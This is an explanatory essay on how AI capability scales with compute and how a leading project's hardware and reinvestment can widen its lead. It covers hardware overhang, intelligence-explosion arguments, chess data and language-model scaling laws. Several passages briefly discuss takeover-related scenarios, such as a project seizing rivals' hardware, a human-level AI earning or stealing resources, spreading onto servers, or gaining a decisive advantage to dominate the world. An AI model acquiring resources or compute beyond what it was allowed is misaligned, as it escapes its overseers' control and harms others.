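# Returns to scaling AI onto more hardware, and how reinvesting profits in compute can widen a leading project's lead

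## Compute, returns and leads: the terms and the basic arithmetic

Modern AI systems run on large numbers of specialized chips, and the organizations that build these systems compete for the chips. "Returns to hardware" means the gain in capability a project gets from multiplying its processing power by a given amount while its methods stay the same. Suppose the leading project doubles its hardware. How much better does its AI get, and does its lead grow when its rivals are buying chips too? Much of the answer is arithmetic, but it rests on assumptions that can fail.

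### What the chips do

An AI chip does many multiplications and additions at the same time, and these make up most of the work in training or using a model. Thousands of chips work together in a data center. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, says in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* that the standard measure of a chip's speed is floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single addition or multiplication.

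Compute is the processing power available for AI work, measured either in operations performed or in chips owned or rented. Since chips differ in speed, people usually convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each had between about 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with wide error ranges.

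A project can use compute in three ways. One is training, which produces a model. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, as it processes text cut into short pieces called tokens. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice reaches perhaps 30% of that, so 10,000 of them need a little over three weeks.

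Running compute, also called inference compute, is used to run the finished model, whether to answer customers or to keep many copies working on one problem. Research compute is used for experiments that test ideas for better models. Research can use more compute than the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the training runs behind released models took only about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. The shares were 12% and 23% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. (Experiments leave chips idle more often than big training runs do, so the final runs' shares would be somewhat higher if measured in operations performed.) If a project doubles its chips and divides them in the same proportions as before, it trains its next model on twice the compute, runs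 twice as many experiments and runs twice as many copies of the finished model, each with its own returns.

Methods improve as well as machines. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute achieve more, and in practice people use the term for better training data too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. A new method shifts the whole curve to the left, because every level of capability now takes less compute. The size of the shift gives an exchange rate between methods and machines. If a new method gets the old results with a third of the compute, a project with 100,000 chips is where it would have been with 300,000 chips and the old method. Effective compute combines the two:

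effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms

The growth rate of that efficiency is very uncertain. The essay's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

### Logarithmic returns

Capability usually rises with the logarithm of compute, so each further step up requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount. If going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 raises capability by one step, the next step takes 100,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This is more an observed regularity than a derived law, and it has been observed most thoroughly in language models. One plausible reason is that a model learns the common patterns in its data first. Each later batch of patterns is rarer, so learning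 it takes several times as much data and a larger model to store it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the idea a usable form. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into a single capability score. They did not assume that the score depends on compute, but it turned out to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

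C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of operations in training, b is the quality of the algorithms, and k is how strongly capability rises as compute is multiplied. The average estimate of k is 0.168, so doubling compute adds 0.168 × ln(2), or about 0.12 units of capability. The step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 0.55 units, so doubling compute alone would give about a fifth of that gain. The value of k is uncertain because it comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave figures between 0.12 and 0.20.

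If two projects have equally good algorithms, b cancels when one subtracts the follower's score from the leader's:

gap = k × ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

The gap depends only on the ratio of the two projects' hardware. Suppose a leader has 200,000 chips and a follower has 100,000. If both quadruple their stock in a year, the difference grows from 100,000 chips to 400,000, but the ratio is still two and the gap is still 0.12 units. If the leader doubles its stock and the follower adds nothing, the ratio rises from two to four and the gap from 0.12 to 0.23 units. The leader's doubling therefore widens the gap only to the extent that the follower fails to match it.

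A constant gap on a test scale may not be constant in practice. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead measures an AI by the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long the tasks take people. The paper estimates that this length grows as training compute to the power of about 0.45, so doubling compute makes it 1.37 times as long. If a leader has twice the follower's compute, its AI can manage tasks 22 minutes longer when the follower's AI can manage one-hour tasks, and 37 hours longer when the follower's AI can manage 100-hour tasks.

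*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is more speculative and assumes steeper returns. It supposes that, once AI matches top professionals, each tenfold increase in effective compute could simultaneously yield three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a twentyfold improvement in rank among human professionals. Logarithmic returns on a particular scale therefore don't show that extra compute is of little use.

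### From a compute ratio to a lead in time

A lead is the distance between the leading project and the next, measured as a compute ratio, a capability gap or the time the follower needs to catch up. For example, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) had been trailing the best closed ones by 8 points on its capability index, or four months.

The step from a ratio to a time is short. If the follower's compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it has gᵗ times what it has now. It reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ equals the ratio between them, which gives:

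lead in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(follower's yearly growth factor)

With fourfold yearly growth, a twofold advantage is worth ln(2) ÷ ln(4), which is half a year. Fourfold is a realistic figure, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. Slower growth makes the same ratio worth more time:

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Follower's compute doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Quadruples yearly |
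|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 25 months | 20 months |

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a pause in AI development between two rival countries, uses the same equivalence: a follower with half the leader's compute is where the leader was six months earlier. In its main case, it also assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so that follower has 71% of the leader's research capacity.

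The formula gives the time until the follower has as much hardware as the leader has today. The follower needs less time than that to match the leader's present AI, because its methods also improve in the meantime. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the denominator becomes ln(g × a). Ho and colleagues' central estimate for a is about six, although their three model families are consistent with anything from one to fifty. With the central estimate and fourfold annual hardware growth, a twofold compute advantage gives a lead of ln(2) ÷ ln(24) years, or between two and three months.

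On this arithmetic, a hardware lead is worth more when algorithms are hard to improve. The twofold advantage lasts nearly the full six months when algorithms barely improve and a is close to one, but less than three months when they improve quickly. This applies to a project that simply has more chips than its rival, and may not apply to one that uses its chips to search for better algorithms.

### What the formula leaves out

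The arithmetic so far applies to projects with the same algorithms, data and quality of staff, but real projects differ in all three. Mertens and colleagues found that one company can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in compute efficiency. If a project's compute grows fourfold a year, it takes more than two and a half years to make up a fortyfold difference. Such differences matter less among the very best models, where the researchers attribute 80–90% of performance to training compute.

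Better methods help a follower catch up only if the leader gains less from them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers a project with a tenth of its rival's compute. If both sides gain equally from a new technique, the gap stays tenfold. Published ideas reach everyone, and researchers change employers in both directions. The leader can also run more experiments and probably has better staff. The one clear asymmetry the essay identifies is that a follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is usually called distillation. The author's weak guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. If it made the follower's compute go three times as far, the 20-month lead in the table would shrink to about 10 months.

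The gap formula treats the slope k as fixed, but some inventions are worth more to a project with more compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. An invention like this shifts the curve and also makes it steeper. This raises k, so the gap widens even if the compute ratio stays the same. The experiments were tiny compared with any commercial training run, so the strength of the effect at full scale is uncertain. If it is strong, sharing an algorithm helps the follower less than it would if k were fixed.

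### Three ways to widen a lead

The most obvious way for a project to get more hardware is to sell what its AI can do and use the proceeds, or money borrowed against them, to buy it. This widens a lead only if more hardware produces a better AI, the better AI brings in more money, and the project uses that money to buy chips faster than its rivals do. The last condition is hard to meet. If the leader's compute quadruples each year and the follower's triples, the ratio between them grows by a third a year. With Ho and colleagues' value of k, that widens the capability gap by about 0.05 units a year, or roughly one month of progress at the pace they measured for the best models.

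The process also has a limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples. They hold about 80% of it within five years, and after that they cannot grow much faster than the stock. Language-model training and large runs of parallel agents provide evidence on the first link in this chain, from hardware to capability. The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI provide evidence on the financial links, and the records of xAI, Meta and DeepSeek show how much a company's rank can differ from what its compute would suggest.

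A leader can instead improve its algorithms faster than its rivals, which raises its effective compute without new chips. This still takes hardware, both for experiments and for AI systems that do research. Epoch AI notes that leading companies can run more copies of the best AI on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed. Here the difficulty of improving algorithms has the opposite effect, because a given amount of research compute yields less when the next gain is harder to find. A 2010 argument about software that arrives after hardware has become cheap concerns how much such a discovery is worth to whoever makes it first. Two later analyses of automated AI research examine whether each gain can help produce the next.

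The last way is to take hardware from others. This raises the ratio more than buying the same amount, because it adds to the leader's compute and subtracts from the follower's. Suppose the leader has two million chips and the follower has one million. If the leader buys another half million, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5, and at fourfold yearly growth the lead grows from six months to eight. If it takes the half million from the follower instead, the ratio rises to 5 and the lead to fourteen months. The limits on this route are legal and military more than financial. Its test case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025.

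## The 2010 argument that late software meets cheap hardware

When two projects have equally good algorithms, a hardware lead lasts longer if those algorithms are hard to improve. In 2010 Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, described another effect of difficult algorithms. They considered a world in which nobody can yet write a program as capable as a person, while the computers that could run one get cheaper every year. The longer the program takes to invent, the more hardware is available to run it, so the change comes later but more suddenly.

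### From cheap computers to a sudden change

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast that several writers on AI had made in some version. In this forecast, computers with the processing power of a human brain become cheap within a few decades, and someone works out the software within another two decades, which puts human-level AI before 2060.

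Sandberg set out the rest of the reasoning in a 2010 post, *Why early singularities are softer*. A singularity here is the very fast change that might follow once machines can improve machines. Sandberg doubts the forecast's step from hardware to software. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. Sandberg attributes this to serial bottlenecks in AI research, which are steps that must happen one after another. New algorithms need rare insights, and researchers often can't plan the next experiment until they have the result of the last one, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't outdo a thousand working for ten.

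Suppose someone finally writes the program. With more hardware it can think faster, think better or run in more copies, and each of these lets it do more work on its own successors. The initial speed of AI progress therefore depends on how much spare hardware there is.

If hardware was the constraint all along, the first human-level program appears as soon as a rich project can afford a machine that barely runs it. Little hardware is left over, so further growth has to wait for better chips. If software was the constraint, hardware passed the necessary level years earlier and kept improving, so the program's owners can run many copies, or a very fast one, from the first day.

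The usual name for this surplus is hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of existing hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Salamon (2011), also at the Singularity Institute, likewise argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first human-level AIs at far more than human speed.

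Sandberg concluded that an optimist about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while a pessimist should expect a late and sharp one. It seemed "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". Sandberg considered the sharp version dangerous because society would be unprepared and the advantage of moving first would tempt projects to compromise on safety. The post raises the possibility of deliberately slowing the improvement of computer chips, though Sandberg doubted anyone would want to.

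### The worked case: one budget, three arrival dates

Suppose a project has $10 million for hardware, and in year 0 this buys a machine that could run exactly one copy of a human-level program, if anybody had one. Computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If the program arrives t years later, the same budget runs

copies = 2^(t/2)

| Program arrives | Copies the budget runs | Hardware cost per copy | Work done in a six-month head start |
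|---|---|---|---|
| When hardware first suffices | 1 | $10 million | half a copy-year |
| 10 years later | 32 | $312,500 | 16 copy-years |
| 20 years later | 1,024 | about $9,800 | 512 copy-years |

The last column applies if a rival with the same budget needs six months to reproduce the program. A six-month lead is worth very little if the program arrives on time, but a great deal if it arrives twenty years late. Hard algorithms therefore make the discovery more valuable, but they don't make the project with the most chips more likely to discover the program, because researchers in this scenario don't lack chips. By year 20, a group with $100,000 could run ten copies.

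Developing the software late makes the jump in copies more sudden, but it doesn't let a project run more of them. A project that had the program in year 0 and spent the same $10 million on new machines in year 20 would also run 1,024 copies. It would have reached that number through ten doublings over two decades, with time to adjust along the way, and would probably have a much better program by the end.

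However, the serial bottlenecks that delay the program would also limit what 1,024 copies of it could achieve. If ten times as many human researchers can't do ten years' work in one, it is unclear why copies of a human-level program could. The copy-years in the table measure effort, and the resulting progress could be much smaller. Extra speed would help more than extra copies, since a faster thinker finishes a sequence of steps sooner, but it wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes a month to run. Hardware trends have also favored copies over speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Shulman worked, noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that growth in processors' serial speed had almost stopped.

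### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on what comes after the first burst

An overhang determines how much the first program can do immediately. Whether growth continues depends on what Yudkowsky called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more mental work an AI can do after using its earlier work to obtain more computing power or better algorithms.

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because growth depended on the small share of neutrons that are released after a delay. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, so the length of each cycle can matter as much as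 the return on it.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to spread onto existing machines before it waited for a new generation of chips, because waiting for new chip factories would make each cycle take years, while buying time on servers already in data centers would keep it very short.

He described three outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one because returns are logarithmic. A million units of work yield about 14 more (the natural logarithm of a million), and adding those 14 raises the next yield by only about 0.00001. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above one and a single system improves very quickly.

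Logarithmic returns don't necessarily make growth peter out. The calculation adds the gain in performance to the stock of work as if both were measured in the same units. If each step up in capability instead multiplies the amount of useful work an AI does, growth can continue as long as doubling the work raises capability enough to double the work again. Measurements of test scores against compute aren't enough to determine whether it does.

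Yudkowsky also argued that better algorithms increase the benefit of adding hardware, so an AI design that fizzles on a modest computer might take off on a large one. He imagined an incautious group running a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power, but saw almost no way to estimate how likely such a jump was. His main positive evidence was human evolution, in which only a roughly fourfold increase in brain size came with enormous gains in ability. As he acknowledged, language and larger populations account for some of what people can do and chimpanzees can't, so this is weak evidence about k for an AI.

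Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the same question into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI supplies its own optimization power in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and if recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

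Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low for a while around human level, partly because of overhangs. A project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. An AI might also quickly read the large body of human writing it had not yet learned from, or a single missing insight might complete a system whose other parts were ready. He expected effort to rise at the same time, first as investors took notice and then as the AI took over most of the work of improving itself, a point he called the crossover. He thought a takeoff from human level to superintelligence was more likely to take minutes to years than decades.

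In Bostrom's terms, the algorithms in Shulman and Sandberg's late-software scenario have high recalcitrance before the breakthrough, and the hardware has low recalcitrance after it. The hardware's recalcitrance stays low only until the project has bought all the spare machines it can. After that, the project can add hardware only as fast as factories make it.

In his next chapter, Bostrom considers whether the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He thought a lead of months might suffice if the takeoff was fast. The worked case helps explain why, since 1,024 copies can do a lot of work in six months that a rival hasn't done, though that work matters only if it compounds.

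Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, doubted that it would. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014) she laid out the argument in ten steps and identified the most controversial as the claim that fast progress before the crossover leads to explosive growth or means that the crossover is close. In her example, Google makes search 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, this saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only about 1.0005 times as fast. A project must supply a large share of its own inputs before the feedback speeds it up much. Later growth models, such as the one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this feedback with no additional hardware.

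### Hanson's reply: innovations spread

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008, and MIRI (2013), formerly the Singularity Institute, published the exchange as a book. Hanson agreed that machines would probably do almost all mental work eventually, and he had predicted that the economy would then have a doubling time of a month to a year. But he found it implausible that one project, starting with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could outgrow everyone else combined.

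Hanson regards intelligence as a large collection of separate abilities, each of which needs its own improvements. A project that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for more research but also benefits customers and competitors. If the project keeps the improvement secret, rivals can't build on it, but the project loses revenue it could have used to grow. Better software also helps people outside the project make still better software, so this feedback speeds up progress worldwide without necessarily favoring the leader. Hanson compares the idea of a single breakthrough project to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith could invent industry alone and then command the town to bow down.

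This is compatible with a large overhang. If the program in the worked case leaks after two weeks instead of six months, everyone with $10 million can soon run 1,024 copies, and the discoverer's head start shrinks from 512 copy-years to about 39. The world would still change abruptly, but nobody would be far ahead. The dispute is therefore largely about how fast ideas or programs leak compared with how fast their owner can use them to make further improvements.

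Events since then have supported part of each position. Language models acquire many abilities from one general training process, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that progress must come one ability at a time. His view of how innovations spread has held up better, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

### Chess as a test

Computer chess offers decades of data on both programs and machines, with strength measured on a single scale, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available game points, and one rated 200 above should score about 76%.

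Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and compared their ratings with the computing power they used. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected several rating lists and older experiments. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, played a 2013 version of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, against a 2021 version while varying their thinking time.

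| Study | Elo points from a doubling of compute | Share of progress from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | about 73 | 88% |
| Grace | 60 for a faster processor, 40 for twice as many processors | about half |
| Hippke | about 63 | 30–50% |

Estimates of the gain per doubling agree fairly well, although Grace describes her figures as forum folklore. They fit the logarithmic pattern only over a middle range. In the discussion under Christiano (2021), *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, one participant estimated that a doubling adds about 300 points on very weak hardware, but only about 30 after ten doublings.

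The shares are much further apart, mostly because the studies count different things as hardware progress. Thompson and colleagues fitted a line to data from sixty years in which programs and machines improved together. When programmers rewrote their software to exploit bigger computers, the method counted the benefit as computing power. Christiano, who took up the question after a discussion with Shulman, proposed separating three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He suggested running a new program on old hardware and an old program on new hardware.

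Hippke's 2021 experiment is a partial version of the second test. An affordable processor in 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one in 2013, which gave the old version 189 more points, but the old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one. Hippke calculated hardware's share by dividing the 189 points by the gap between the versions, which was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. But those gaps were measured on equal hardware, so the hardware gain should be added to them before dividing. That would put hardware's share nearer a quarter to a third. The experiment covered only very fast games.

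Christiano's other test, running a new program on an old machine, comes closest to the 2010 argument. Hippke had already tried it in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). In 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke took the much later program Stockfish 8 and limited how many positions it could examine, to imitate slower computers. It still played at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850, with the power of a 486 processor that went on sale in 1994. An ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched the champion three years before the supercomputer did, if anyone had known how to program it. Hippke estimated that the overhang peaked at a little over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. He didn't run the program on a real 486, where memory limits might have weakened it.

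Hippke's figures also show two ways an owner could use such a surplus. Stockfish 8 needed 68 million instructions per second to play at Kasparov's level, and at 100 billion its rating was about 3400. A machine that fast could play about 1,470 games at once at Kasparov's level, or it could play a single game 550 points above his level, enough to score about 96% against him.

So the overhang in chess was large, but the expected sudden change did not happen. Grace found that the best programs gained around 50 points a year over four decades, fairly smoothly until the last few years of her data. Progress was gradual even though software lagged far behind what the hardware allowed, a combination that Sandberg found hard to defend. This happened because even a mediocre program can play chess. Developers found hundreds of small improvements and released each on the machines of the day, so there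 was never a large surplus left for a single program to exploit.

The 2010 argument therefore works only if the software arrives late and is of little use until the last piece is in place. Grace's data contain something like this on a small scale among solvers, programs that search for a way to make a long logical formula true. On one formula, solvers from 1994 had found no answer after 3,000 seconds, while a solver from 1996 took 0.21 seconds. But the researcher who collected these cases chose them to show fast progress, and improvements across the six fields Grace studied were mostly incremental.

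The chess overhang may also be overstated because programmers in 1994 might not have been able to write Stockfish 8, however skilled they were. As Christiano points out, some of the knowledge in modern programs came from playing or analyzing enormous numbers of games on large computers. A commenter on his post gives a stronger example from the board game Go. KataGo, which relies on a trained neural network, plays at a high amateur level on a single processor core, while older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. But training such a network takes far more computing power than using it. In cases like this, better software comes partly from better hardware, so measuring how little computing power the finished program needs exaggerates how long the hardware was good enough before the software existed.

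### If developers already use all the hardware they can afford

The main objection to the overhang is that if hardware is cheap and useful, researchers will already use a lot of it while they are trying to build the program. Participants in Grace's reading group raised this in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*. They thought that by the time AI reaches human level, its developers will probably have used up the easy gains from hardware and existing text, and that these gains are one-off in any case.

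One reply in the same discussion is that the right algorithm may be so unlike earlier ones that it doesn't work at all until someone completes it. This is the threshold argument again. Another reply is that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that its makers never had. Those resources might matter for a few people in a basement, but much less for a project that already has the budget of a large government program.

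Language models fit the objection well. Their capability rises with training compute, so developers have had a strong reason to spend as much as they can on it at each stage. This is the case in the 2010 argument where hardware is the constraint, and Sandberg himself predicted a gradual start for that case.

Even so, a project that uses all its hardware for training has spare capacity when the training ends. Hippke notes that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips train a model on 10 trillion tokens in about three weeks. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the same chips could in principle produce 30 trillion tokens in the next three weeks. That is enough for about 300,000 copies producing 50 tokens a second each. Chips are usually much less efficient at producing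 text than at training, but even a tenth of that number would be 30,000 copies.

This surplus can arise without a delay in software, and it goes to whoever owns the training cluster. But it is less sudden than the overhang of 1,024 copies in the worked case, because a company that trains a new model was probably already running many copies of the previous one. Better copies replace the old ones, and the number of copies need not jump.

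Buying more hardware doesn't recreate the 2010 scenario either. A project that already has a tenth of the world's AI compute can grow at most tenfold by acquiring the rest, a little over three doublings, compared with ten in the twenty-year case. Its purchases would also drive up prices. There are far more computers in general, but most are of little use for this. Hippke found that a chess program built on a neural network was less suited to old machines than a conventional program, and expected some systems not to run on older hardware at all. If powerful AI needs specialized chips, only those chips count toward the overhang.

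Some overhang remains even when chips are scarce and in use, because AI Impacts' definition requires only that people can divert the hardware. If someone finds a much better algorithm, a company can run the new program on chips it had been using for customers or experiments. It gives up the benefit of their previous use, which it will accept if the new program is valuable enough.

Scarcity doesn't stop the stock of compute from growing, either. Under the worked case's assumptions, the amount of compute a fixed budget buys grows sixteenfold in eight years. A company whose compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's recently did, achieves the same growth in two years. At such a company, a breakthrough that arrives two years late therefore has sixteen times as much compute to run on, even though all of it was already in use. In that limited sense, the 2010 argument still holds, because an algorithm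 that is harder to find will have more hardware to run on when someone finds it.

The biggest change is in who benefits. When hardware is cheap and plentiful, a small group with the right idea can run about as many copies as it needs, and its lead lasts until someone else learns the idea. When chips are scarce, most of the benefit goes to the companies that already have them. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could copy the program the next day and still run only a tenth as many copies.

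## Language models: what more training compute has bought

If a rival with fewer chips trains its own models, it has to use less compute, so the models are worse. Researchers can estimate how much worse using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

### Loss and the formula for it

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, averaged over a large body of text. A model that gives the right token 50% has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. Lower is better. The usual formula is

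L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too small a model and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Researchers estimate A, B, a and b from experiments.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. The best split between model size and data is where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The best model size then grows as compute to the power b/(a + b), the best amount of data grows as compute to the power a/(a + b), and the reducible part of the loss (everything above E) shrinks as compute to the power −ab/(a + b).

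Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They advised spending most new compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times as large and train it on less than twice as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about the same compute because it was trained on more than four times as much text.

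Later work mostly supported the 2022 paper. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Kaplan's team misjudged the exponents because it used small models, left some of their parameters out of the count, and used the same warm-up period at the start of every run. The 2022 paper's split gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but companies now often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

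Hoffmann's fitted exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which make ab/(a + b) about 0.154. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write the result in terms of compute alone:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Ten times the compute multiplies the first term by 10^−0.155, or 0.70, so the reducible loss falls by 30%. Halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Later experiments with different data and a different way of cutting text into tokens gave exponents of 0.09 to 0.11, which means a tenfold increase in compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss.

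### What a lower loss is worth

Because most of the loss is irreducible, total loss falls only slightly as training compute grows. Under the formula above, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations lowers it from 1.84 to 1.80. Whether this reduction matters depends on the task.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses an idealized calculation to connect loss to test scores. If a model with reducible loss r has a chance e^−r of getting each token right, its chance of getting all T tokens of an answer right is e^−rT. The table applies this formula to the 2022 law.

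| Training operations | Reducible loss | 1-token answer right | 10-token answer right | 50-token answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 87% | 24% | 0.08% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.070 | 93% | 50% | 3% |

The same tenfold increase barely changes the one-token score, but it can multiply the fifty-token score by more than eight. Real answers are more complicated, since some tokens are much harder than others and a model can often correct a mistake. But the pattern helps explain why scores on many tests stay near zero for a long time, rise quickly and then flatten out.

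Average loss also doesn't show which tokens a model got better at predicting. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic. Sums make up a tiny share of all text, so learning to add is useful but barely lowers a model's average loss. Getting better at predicting the boilerplate at the bottom of web pages might lower the loss more without making the model more useful.

Small reductions in a model's error rate can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps and any error ruins the task, it has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it has the same chance of finishing a 138-step task. A user can then delegate a project twice as long, even though someone checking each step would see reliability rise only from 99% to 99.5%.

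If errors fell in proportion to reducible loss, ten times the compute would let a model complete tasks only 1.4 times as long. The exponent of 0.45 measured by Whitfill and colleagues implies tasks 2.8 times as long. Loss on ordinary text may therefore be a poor guide to errors on long tasks, or the measured exponent may partly reflect better methods.

### Compute and broad test scores

Mertens and colleagues compared training compute directly with test scores, without using loss as an intermediate step. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in log-odds), which would take a model from 50% to 69% correct answers, or from 90% to 95%.

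Scores vary widely around this average. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for about a third of the differences in scores, and peculiarities of individual models for nearly half. Compute is the main factor only among the best models, as the 80–90% figure for the frontier indicated.

Ten times the compute adds 0.39 units on the broader scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. That equals about eight months of progress, since the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. The researchers also found that their scale tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete. Their conversion implies that ten times the compute lets models complete tasks about four times as long, a somewhat larger increase than Whitfill and colleagues' exponent gives.

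The ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other. If the models' algorithms were equally good, a 3.3-fold difference in training compute would be enough to produce that gap. Neither dataset includes models released in 2026. Both rely on tests with clear right answers, so they may miss differences that matter in longer, messier work.

### Hardware's share of progress

In their central estimate, Ho and colleagues attribute roughly half of recent progress to better algorithms and half to more training compute. Of the 0.55 units gained each year, better algorithms would have supplied about 0.30 if training compute had stayed constant. The other 0.25 comes, by their formula, from compute growing 4.4-fold a year. Because the slope k is uncertain, the algorithmic part could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

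Mertens and colleagues seem to attribute much more of the progress to hardware. In their data, shared algorithmic progress made compute 7.5 times as effective, while the compute used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 80% of the combined growth.

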